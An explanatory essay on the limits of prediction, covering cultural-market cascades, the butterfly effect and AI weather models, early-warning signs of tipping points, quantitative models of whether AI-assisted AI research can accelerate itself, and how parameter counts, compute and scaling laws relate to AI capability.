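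Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who chose alone, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, this false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

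Real markets differ from this one in many ways, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger where advertising and critics also play a part. A record company sees only one world, in which listeners seem to agree about what is good, so success looks predictable afterwards even though it is much harder to predict beforehand. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues had detailed information about Twitter users, their posts and their past success, but could explain less than half of the variation in the size of cascades.

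### What a butterfly can change

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout, which rounded one value from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run matched the old one at first. Then the difference doubled about every four days, and during the second simulated month the two runs stopped resembling each other at all. In the title of a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

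A tornado gets its energy from warm, moist air and strong winds, which are there whether or not a butterfly flaps its wings. A small disturbance can only change which of many possible sequences of weather occurs. It is as likely to prevent a particular tornado as to cause one, and it doesn't change how many tornadoes Texas usually has. Nobody has shown in a realistic weather model that a disturbance as small as a wingbeat can do even this, and friction in the air may damp it out first.

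Forecasters never know the state of the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts with an error. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in 15 days.

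If the doubling time were always five days, halving the initial error would always gain another five days, and better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Lorenz argued in 1969 that they cannot, because errors grow faster in small features of the weather, such as individual clouds, and then spread to larger ones. Each halving therefore gains less time than the last. If the first gained five days, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on, all the halvings together could never gain more than ten. Many specialists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this faster growth of very small errors.

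Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until each forecast matched the weather that had actually followed as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86 percent. In 61 cases that they optimised over a longer period, the forecasts remained practically useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33. Errors doubled every 5.8 days for most of the first two weeks, although this rate partly reflects faults in the model.

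No forecaster could make these adjustments in advance, because they require knowing the weather the forecast is supposed to predict. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 percent.

AI weather models also seem to lack the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that very small errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but much more slowly in AI models. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In a version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time instead of 24, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts stayed skilful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*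 (2026) cites evidence that GenCast, an AI model that produces a range of possible forecasts, also underestimates how fast the smallest errors grow.

GraphCast can follow the large patterns of real weather for about a month if it begins from the right starting conditions. This does not show whether anyone could find those conditions in time, or whether the atmosphere is less sensitive to small changes than Lorenz thought. Earlier experiments with physics-based models put the limit of prediction at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics.

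### Forecasting the state instead of the trigger

A meteorologist cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, Fermi predicted the layer at which his pile would become critical, although he could not have said which neutron would start a lasting chain. An epidemiologist who knows how many people in a town are immune to measles can estimate whether an outbreak could grow there, without knowing who might bring the disease.

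A disease's reproduction number (R), the load on a power line and the dryness of a forest are easier to forecast than a trigger because they usually change more slowly and people can measure them. People can also act on them. Vaccination lowers R whoever the first patient is, and a grid operator can reduce the load without knowing which line will fail.

Some states are hard to measure, however. Granovetter's two crowds differed only in one person's threshold, a difference that a survey would probably miss. The R of a new disease or song is unknown until it has started to spread. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of approaching change in a system's ordinary behaviour.

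### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A stable system returns to its resting point after a small disturbance. Suppose a fraction a of the disturbance remains after each step, so aⁿ remains after n steps. As the system approaches a tipping point where its stable state disappears, a rises towards 1 and recovery slows. Random disturbances then accumulate, because new ones arrive before the old ones have faded. If they are equally strong at every step, the variance of the system's fluctuations is 1/(1 − a²) times what it would be if each disturbance vanished after one step.

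The committed minorities in Ishikawa and Fontanari's equation illustrate this, if we assume that people can leave as well as join. There, a is the slope of the participation curve at its resting point, and the tipping point is a committed share of 11.1 percent:

| Committed share | Participation | Disturbance left after one step | Steps to halve it | Variance of fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
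| 5% | 6% | 32% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 17% | 75% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 11% | 22% | 93% | 9.1 | 7.1 |

Recovery takes nearly four times as long at 11 percent as at 10. An observer can notice the slowdown without disturbing the system, because slower recovery also makes fluctuations larger and each measurement more similar to the one before.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested these signs on a whole lake in an experiment published in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to a small lake in Michigan until its food web changed. They compared measurements of the lake's algae with those from a nearby lake they had left alone, and found warning signs more than a year before the change was complete.

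The warning signs have done worse in lakes where nobody planned the change. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested many indicators on plankton records from lakes around the world, and most indicators did no better than chance. Few of the abrupt changes in those records appeared to be the kind of tipping point that slow recovery should precede.

False alarms can occur because fluctuations also grow for other reasons, such as more variable weather. Survivorship bias can make an indicator look more reliable than it is if researchers test it only on famous collapses. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. Among the populations that collapsed, the usual warning signs often appeared beforehand, because a run of bad luck can look like slow recovery.

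Warning signs can also be missing before an abrupt change. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found in 2016 that stock prices had become more variable before major crashes, but their recovery from small disturbances had not slowed. A large enough shock can also push a system past a threshold it was not close to.

Some systems have no process that could slow down and give a warning. The five parallel power lines work as steadily just above their tipping load as they do well below it, so only a calculation can reveal the danger.

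## Whether AI research can amplify itself

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which makes AI research a feedback loop. Nobody can see directly how strong the loop is, so researchers have tried to calculate whether it could keep speeding up progress by itself.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a 1965 paper in which the statistician I. J. Good first described this kind of self-amplification. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

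His argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, that machine designs one 5 percent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. If each machine were instead 10 percent better than the one before, the thirtieth successor would be about 17 times as good as the first.

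Some real loops stop producing gains even sooner. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, can translate itself into a faster compiler. But the faster compiler produces the same instructions as the original, so the gain happens only once. A comment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, uses such compilers to show that recursion alone does not produce an explosion.

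### One AI or a whole field

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with Fermi's reactor in 2008, and in a later paper he asked what an AI's multiplication factor would be. If the factor is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so returns may grow only as the logarithm of effort. In that case, an AI that did 1,000 units of work on itself would gain 6.908 units, and adding those to its next effort would raise the gain only to 6.915.

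If the factor is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy as it takes over more mental work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If the factor is far above 1, an AI could improve rapidly by rewriting its own software or obtaining more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky thought this plausible because people had developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent of both.

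In a debate with Yudkowsky, which they later published as a book, Hanson doubted that one AI could get so far ahead. He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its inventions secret and uses each one to improve the others until it can dominate most industries. People have always used tools to improve other tools, he wrote, and some groups of tools improve one another quickly for a while. But these bursts usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the world's economic growth rate.

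He expected progress in AI to come from many small innovations that competitors could copy, as it had after Engelbart's demonstration. The more easily information leaks, the smaller the lead the best competitor can gain. He thought this was why the winners had less lopsided advantages in the transitions to farming and industry than in some earlier transitions.

Neither side had numbers that could settle the matter. In a passage quoted in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the path of a rapid takeoff, because real progress would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks and new insights. The 2026 models are meant only to identify the quantities that determine whether progress amplifies itself.

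According to a research note from METR, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case where AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve the term for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. The difference matters when comparing forecasts. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and experienced forecasters 8 percent, that effective computing power for AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Clark's forecast is about automation and the 2025 forecast is about acceleration, and either could happen without the other.

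### Whether a gain grows or fades

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a multiplication factor for AI research:

R_AI = χa/σ.

The recursive gain, a, is how much one more unit of AI capability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. Only a share of this gain, χ, gets through testing, training and deployment to benefit the next system. The last term, σ, is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises.

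Suppose one unit of capability could make research 12 percent more productive, but only half of that gain, 6 percent, is realized. If each unit also makes further progress 5 percent harder, R_AI is 0.06/0.05, or 1.2. If it makes progress 8 percent harder, R_AI is 0.75.

The ratio R_AI describes what happens after a small extra gain, such as a lucky discovery that puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its better AI makes research more productive, but the laboratory also reaches the harder problems sooner. The lead grows from one generation of AI to the next if R_AI is above 1, because the added productivity then outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if R_AI is below 1.

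Fast progress does not show that R_AI is above 1. A laboratory that doubles its staff and computers may progress twice as fast, but it also reaches harder problems twice as fast, so R_AI stays the same. Extra computers would raise R_AI only if they also changed the feedback loop, for instance by letting the laboratory test more of the AI's ideas.

A laboratory's R_AI could also pass 1 without the laboratory noticing. Suppose research at its current pace becomes 2.7 times harder each year, and an improvement takes six months to benefit the next system. If R_AI were 1.1, an extra gain would take almost 11 years to double. A graph of benchmark scores would show nothing unusual for most of that time.

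Burtsev simulated AI progress from 2026 with different values of a. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, and superintelligence as much better performance on the same tests. Without feedback from AI, AGI would take 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts. He also assumed that progress gets harder as capability approaches a fixed limit, which eventually brings R_AI back below 1. The highest value of R_AI in each row follows from his equations:

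| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, R_AI stays well below 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the third row, R_AI barely exceeds 1 and falls back well before AGI, but the wait for AGI still falls by almost half. So feedback can have a large effect even when R_AI is below 1 and AI research cannot amplify itself.

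The dates are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ. The 24-year baseline is also questionable, because the experts in those surveys had probably already allowed for some help from AI. If so, the simulations count part of that help twice.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

AI companies copy published methods, hire one another's staff and use some of the same software. Burtsev shows that such exchanges can make a group of laboratories supercritical when none of them is supercritical alone. If three laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.6, and each also gets a return of 0.25 from gains at each of the other two, then when all three make the same small gain, each gets back 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 times that gain. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these returns.

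He compared three invented research environments:

| Environment | Research effort | Years to first AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Global competition reaches AGI first because it involves the most effort. Open exchange moves fastest from AGI to superintelligence, although it involves the least effort. These rankings depend on the numbers chosen for each environment, including different cycle lengths, so they are weak evidence about any actual policy on openness.

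The mechanism weakens one use of Hanson's objection. If laboratories share thousands of small innovations, a single company is less likely to run away from the others, but the same sharing could push the whole field above 1. A regulator who examined each company separately would not find the reason.

### Adding up the loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies elasticity, a measure from economics, to algorithmic efficiency. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find ways to reach the same AI capability with less training compute.

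Efficiency affects its own growth through two loops. In one, earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add.

Suppose 1 percent more efficiency makes discoveries 0.3 percent faster through the first loop. The same gain also makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability makes discoveries 0.5 percent faster. The second loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the total is 0.7. If the effect of capability on discoveries rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes 1.02.

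This total is the growth exponent, p. If p is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first loop has contributed much less than 1, and steady progress has needed ever more research effort. Whether AI research is different therefore depends mainly on the second loop.

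Their condition closely resembles Burtsev's. Dividing the strength of the second loop by 1 minus the strength of the first gives a ratio like R_AI. In the example, the change raises this ratio from about 0.57 (0.4/0.7) to about 1.03 (0.72/0.7).

### A threshold of 15 percent

To estimate the real strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Judging by past models, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. For AI to sustain that pace without more people or computers, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

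Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9 percent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues found that it slowed them down. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff estimated their speed-up from a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about four times. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded.

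Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it measures how much faster people do their own tasks, and research also needs experiments that take computing time. If people account for a third of research costs, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, making them four times as productive might multiply total research effort by only about 1.6, which would be 3 percent per point.

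Averaging over the whole period since early 2025 could also make the estimate too low for the present. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the recent figure would be about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each additional point has been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too, mainly because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. If research effort tripled each year and everything else stayed the same, the published estimates would imply these thresholds:

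| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the same 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. The calculation shows which measurements matter, but it cannot show with any confidence whether AI research is above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in METR's note and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

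The condition also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies already spend on more computers to build still better AI. Progress could therefore accelerate even if AI's direct contribution to research stayed below the threshold, but the acceleration would then depend on continued growth in spending.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies that sell the models. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of these companies' figures from 2026. Anthropic said the lines of code each engineer merged per day had risen about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

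Neither figure measures research progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many useful discoveries, because AI may write longer programs or do work that nobody would have bothered with before. OpenAI's figure measures an input, and its meaning depends on the starting point, since a 100-fold increase could take the share from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

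Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times, smaller than the gain Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over 16 points, this would be 2 to 4 percent per point. The two groups did different jobs with different tools, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's staff exaggerated. Both surveys, however, rely on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI.

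Tests with set tasks avoid this problem but cover less of a researcher's job. In the companies' recent reports, models outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often failed at complex debugging. Whether a benchmark made AI research look nearly automated or far from it would therefore depend on its mix of optimisation and debugging tasks.

A better measurement would compare successive models directly. A company could randomly assign its research teams to an older or newer model and see which teams made more progress with the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such a trial. They also ask companies to publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI, since they could find no public figures.

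### Where gains get lost

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are already improving themselves but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. His first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can run experiments to reduce a model's error on one test, but lower error does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert estimates that the last 1 to 3 percent of performance accounts for over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training.

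Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about work that cannot be divided. If 5 percent of a project must be done one step at a time, 100 agents can finish it about 17 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents only about 20 times as fast.

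His third reason is that people decide who gets computers worth billions of dollars. Research leaders have to choose between projects, and they are unlikely to give the whole budget to an AI.

The economic model contains a similar bottleneck. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and even eliminating the step would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates until the other step uses most of the computing power. Some improvements also work only at larger scale, so better algorithms may bring little benefit until a company can buy more computers.

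These losses do not by themselves keep R_AI below 1. More than half the neutrons in Fermi's reactor were lost without causing a fission, and the reaction still grew. Whether R_AI exceeds 1 depends on how much gain remains after the losses, which Lambert does not estimate.

Lambert's argument is strongest if human judgement about which experiments to run remains the scarce resource, but that may be changing. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its own researchers' and reported that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the models it released in 2025. This is again a company's assessment of its own product. Choosing well between experiments is also easier than recognising that a whole field needs a new approach, which is the kind of discovery Lambert doubts AI will make soon.

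### How short a cycle can get

Even a strongly supercritical loop takes time to complete each cycle. In AI development, the generation time is the time between an improvement in AI and the next improvement it makes possible. For example, a new training method may help nobody until a company has trained, tested and released a model that uses it.

In Burtsev's model, each cycle can multiply an extra gain by at most R_AI, however many researchers and computers a laboratory has. The gain can therefore grow no faster than ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. This gives the shortest possible doubling times:

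| R_AI | With a six-month cycle | With a one-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 44 months | 7.3 months |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 3.8 months | 0.6 months |

When R_AI is 1.5, shortening the cycle from six months to one has about as much effect as raising R_AI to more than 11. A company that automated its testing could therefore greatly speed up an existing acceleration without making its models any better at research.

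Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses generation time to correct the common prediction that capability will reach infinity at a definite date. The growth law gives this result when its exponent is above 1 because it lets improvements feed back continuously, while real AI systems improve in steps.

With an exponent of 2, capability that starts at 1 and grows continuously becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each improvement instead takes one full unit to feed back, capability is 2 after the first step, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability remains finite after any finite number of steps.

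Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many steps fit into that time. The steps must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total duration is finite. Halving the duration each time is quick enough, as it was for the doublings in the growth law with an exponent of 2. But if the steps last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total duration grows without limit, so they will never all be finished, however much capability each one adds.

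In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halved the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, speed would become infinite after four years. But if no doubling could take less than a month, computers would be 64 times as fast after four years and about 260,000 times as fast after five.

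Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Rewriting the instructions and software around a model can take seconds, but the gains are limited unless the model itself changes. Better methods for training a new model take months to produce results, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips could take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened these cycles, settle into faster exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

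He also warns that a measured elasticity applies only to the period in which it was measured. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the loop may weaken or strengthen later. He suggests that regulators could require companies to report their generation times, which are easier to define than intelligence and would show whether the cycles were getting shorter.

The speed of progress could become a problem even if R_AI never exceeded 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. At the median, two years of software progress would take three months, and safety researchers and governments would have only that long to respond.

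## What the size of an AI system says about its capability

As AI software improves, newer models can do more than older models of the same size. Size is still the figure people quote most often, and several governments have written it into law, because it is easier to state than capability. But people use "size" to mean three different quantities, and a system can be small by one measure and large by another.

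### Parameters, training and use

The three quantities are a model's parameter count, its training compute and its inference compute, which is the arithmetic needed each time someone uses it. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference takes two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

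Two invented models show how these measures can disagree:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 80 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 15 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Inference compute per token (operations) | 16 billion | 160 billion |

Model B has ten times as many parameters as model A, but both used the same amount of training compute. If model A generates ten times as many tokens before it answers, both also use the same amount of inference compute.

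A user can increase inference compute after training has ended. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The company Poetiq wrote software that makes Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers repeatedly. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the puzzles, the software raised the score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle, without changing the model's parameters.

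### What scaling laws predict

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve as its parameters, training text and compute increase. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token probability P, the loss for that token is −ln P.

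Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this law in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

Here L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Hoffmann's group used their results to build a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters, 280 billion, but only 300 billion training tokens, so the two needed similar amounts of training compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60 percent and Chinchilla 67.5 percent.

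The law predicts the average loss over all tokens, and a particular skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 percent to 100 percent, the loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005. A developer who watched only the average would not notice that the model had learned to multiply.

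Models with the same average loss can also have different skills. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models that predicted text equally well but performed very differently on material unlike their training data.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. They called abilities that appear this way emergent. If large models can acquire skills without warning, tests on smaller models don't reliably show what larger ones can do.

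Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument: scores that count only exact answers jump, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
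|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who scored whole answers would see almost no progress while the model's accuracy on each token rose from 50 to 80 percent, followed by rapid progress.

Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied language models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. They compared ten versions of each size, which started training from different random numbers. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. All ten versions learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

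Baherwani's group measured the probability that a model gave to a single correct token, so their scoring could not have created the kind of jump Schaeffer described. The probability stayed close to zero for much of training, then rose sharply when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into a version saved just before it, the earlier version could do most of the task.

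*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in larger language models. Near the size at which a skill usually appears, otherwise identical training runs fall into two groups, one with the skill and one without it. This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Each model either has the skill or lacks it, but if the share of runs that learn it rises steadily from 10 to 90 percent as models grow, the average score also rises steadily.

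A company usually trains a very large model only once, so it gets one draw from this distribution. Larger models did acquire skills earlier and more reliably in these experiments. But the models in the study by Baherwani and colleagues were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple, so it is unclear how many of a frontier model's abilities develop this way.

### Seven million parameters

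The best-known small model to beat much larger ones is the Tiny Recursive Model, which *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced for solving puzzles. Its network has two layers and about 7 million parameters, and it makes up for its small size by running many times on the same puzzle.

The model stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes as lists of numbers. The network first updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the answer and the previous notes. It then updates the answer once, using the notes. It does this three times to complete one improvement step and takes 16 steps, so the network runs 336 times in all. During training, the model receives a correction after every step, which teaches it to improve whatever answer it currently has.

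Jolicoeur-Martineau compared its scores with those of large language models:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The tiny model beat DeepSeek R1 with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. Making it larger could make it worse. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, a two-layer version solved 87.4 percent and a four-layer version solved 79.5 percent. The four-layer version ran fewer times to keep the total computation similar. There were only 1,000 Sudokus to learn from, and the larger network probably learned the details of those puzzles instead of the general method.

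Chollet and colleagues describe an even smaller system, CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and solves 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1. It starts each puzzle from random numbers and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes.

### What drives the tiny model's score

The Tiny Recursive Model attempts 1,000 variants of each ARC-AGI puzzle, which differ in colour, rotation, reflection and position, and gives the most common answer. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that a public version of the model solved 40 percent of puzzles with this vote and 29.25 percent with a single attempt.

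The vote also greatly increases the computation this small model needs. With 336 runs for each of 1,000 variants, the network runs 336,000 times per puzzle. On the largest grids, which have 900 cells, the rule of two operations per parameter gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it could write roughly 57,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, with the same amount of arithmetic. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that reusing parameters shrinks a model's file more than it reduces the computation.

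Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the model depends completely on a label identifying each puzzle. During training, the model learns a list of numbers for each label, and the network receives this list along with the grid. When the researchers replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero. They suggest that the list may work like a stored program for one puzzle, which the small network runs.

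The Tiny Recursive Model's figure of 7 million parameters leaves out the separate list of 512 numbers it stores for every variant of every puzzle. In a related system called URM, such lists account for 448.3 million of 462.0 million parameters, according to *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026). The Tiny Recursive Model's lists therefore probably contain several hundred million numbers in total.

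The model has no learned label for a new puzzle, so it needs more training before it can attempt the puzzle. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that an adapted version completed this training within a competition's computing limits and scored 6.67 percent on unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

How much the loop helps depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, Roye-Azar's group found that the model reached 38.25 percent after its first step and gained only about two points from the remaining steps. The loop helps much more on hard Sudokus. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) built a 5-million-parameter successor that solved 85.1 percent of them with 8 steps and 96.7 percent with 64. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) raised the original model's Sudoku score from 87.28 to 98.75 percent by running many slightly randomised attempts in parallel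 and choosing among them.

These results show that a small network can do difficult but narrow reasoning if it has enough computation and suitable training. ARC-AGI puzzles require no language and almost no knowledge of the world, and a model trained only to fill in grids cannot do much else.

### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller number, but it is the size of a change to a model. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and left its original parameters fixed. They added a correction made from fixed random patterns, with 13 adjustable numbers setting the strength of each pattern. These numbers take up 26 bytes.

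The researchers set the 13 adjustable numbers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours whatever led to correct answers. The model then scored about 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate worked solutions, again adjusting only 13 numbers, it scored 83 percent.

The gain from the 26 bytes depends on which starting score is right. The paper's text gives 76 percent, for a gain of about 15 points, while its results table gives 88.2 percent before training and 91.8 percent after, a gain of 3.6 points. The table takes its starting scores from an earlier paper, so differences in testing could explain the gap. It also lists 76.0 percent for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, so someone may have confused the two models' scores.

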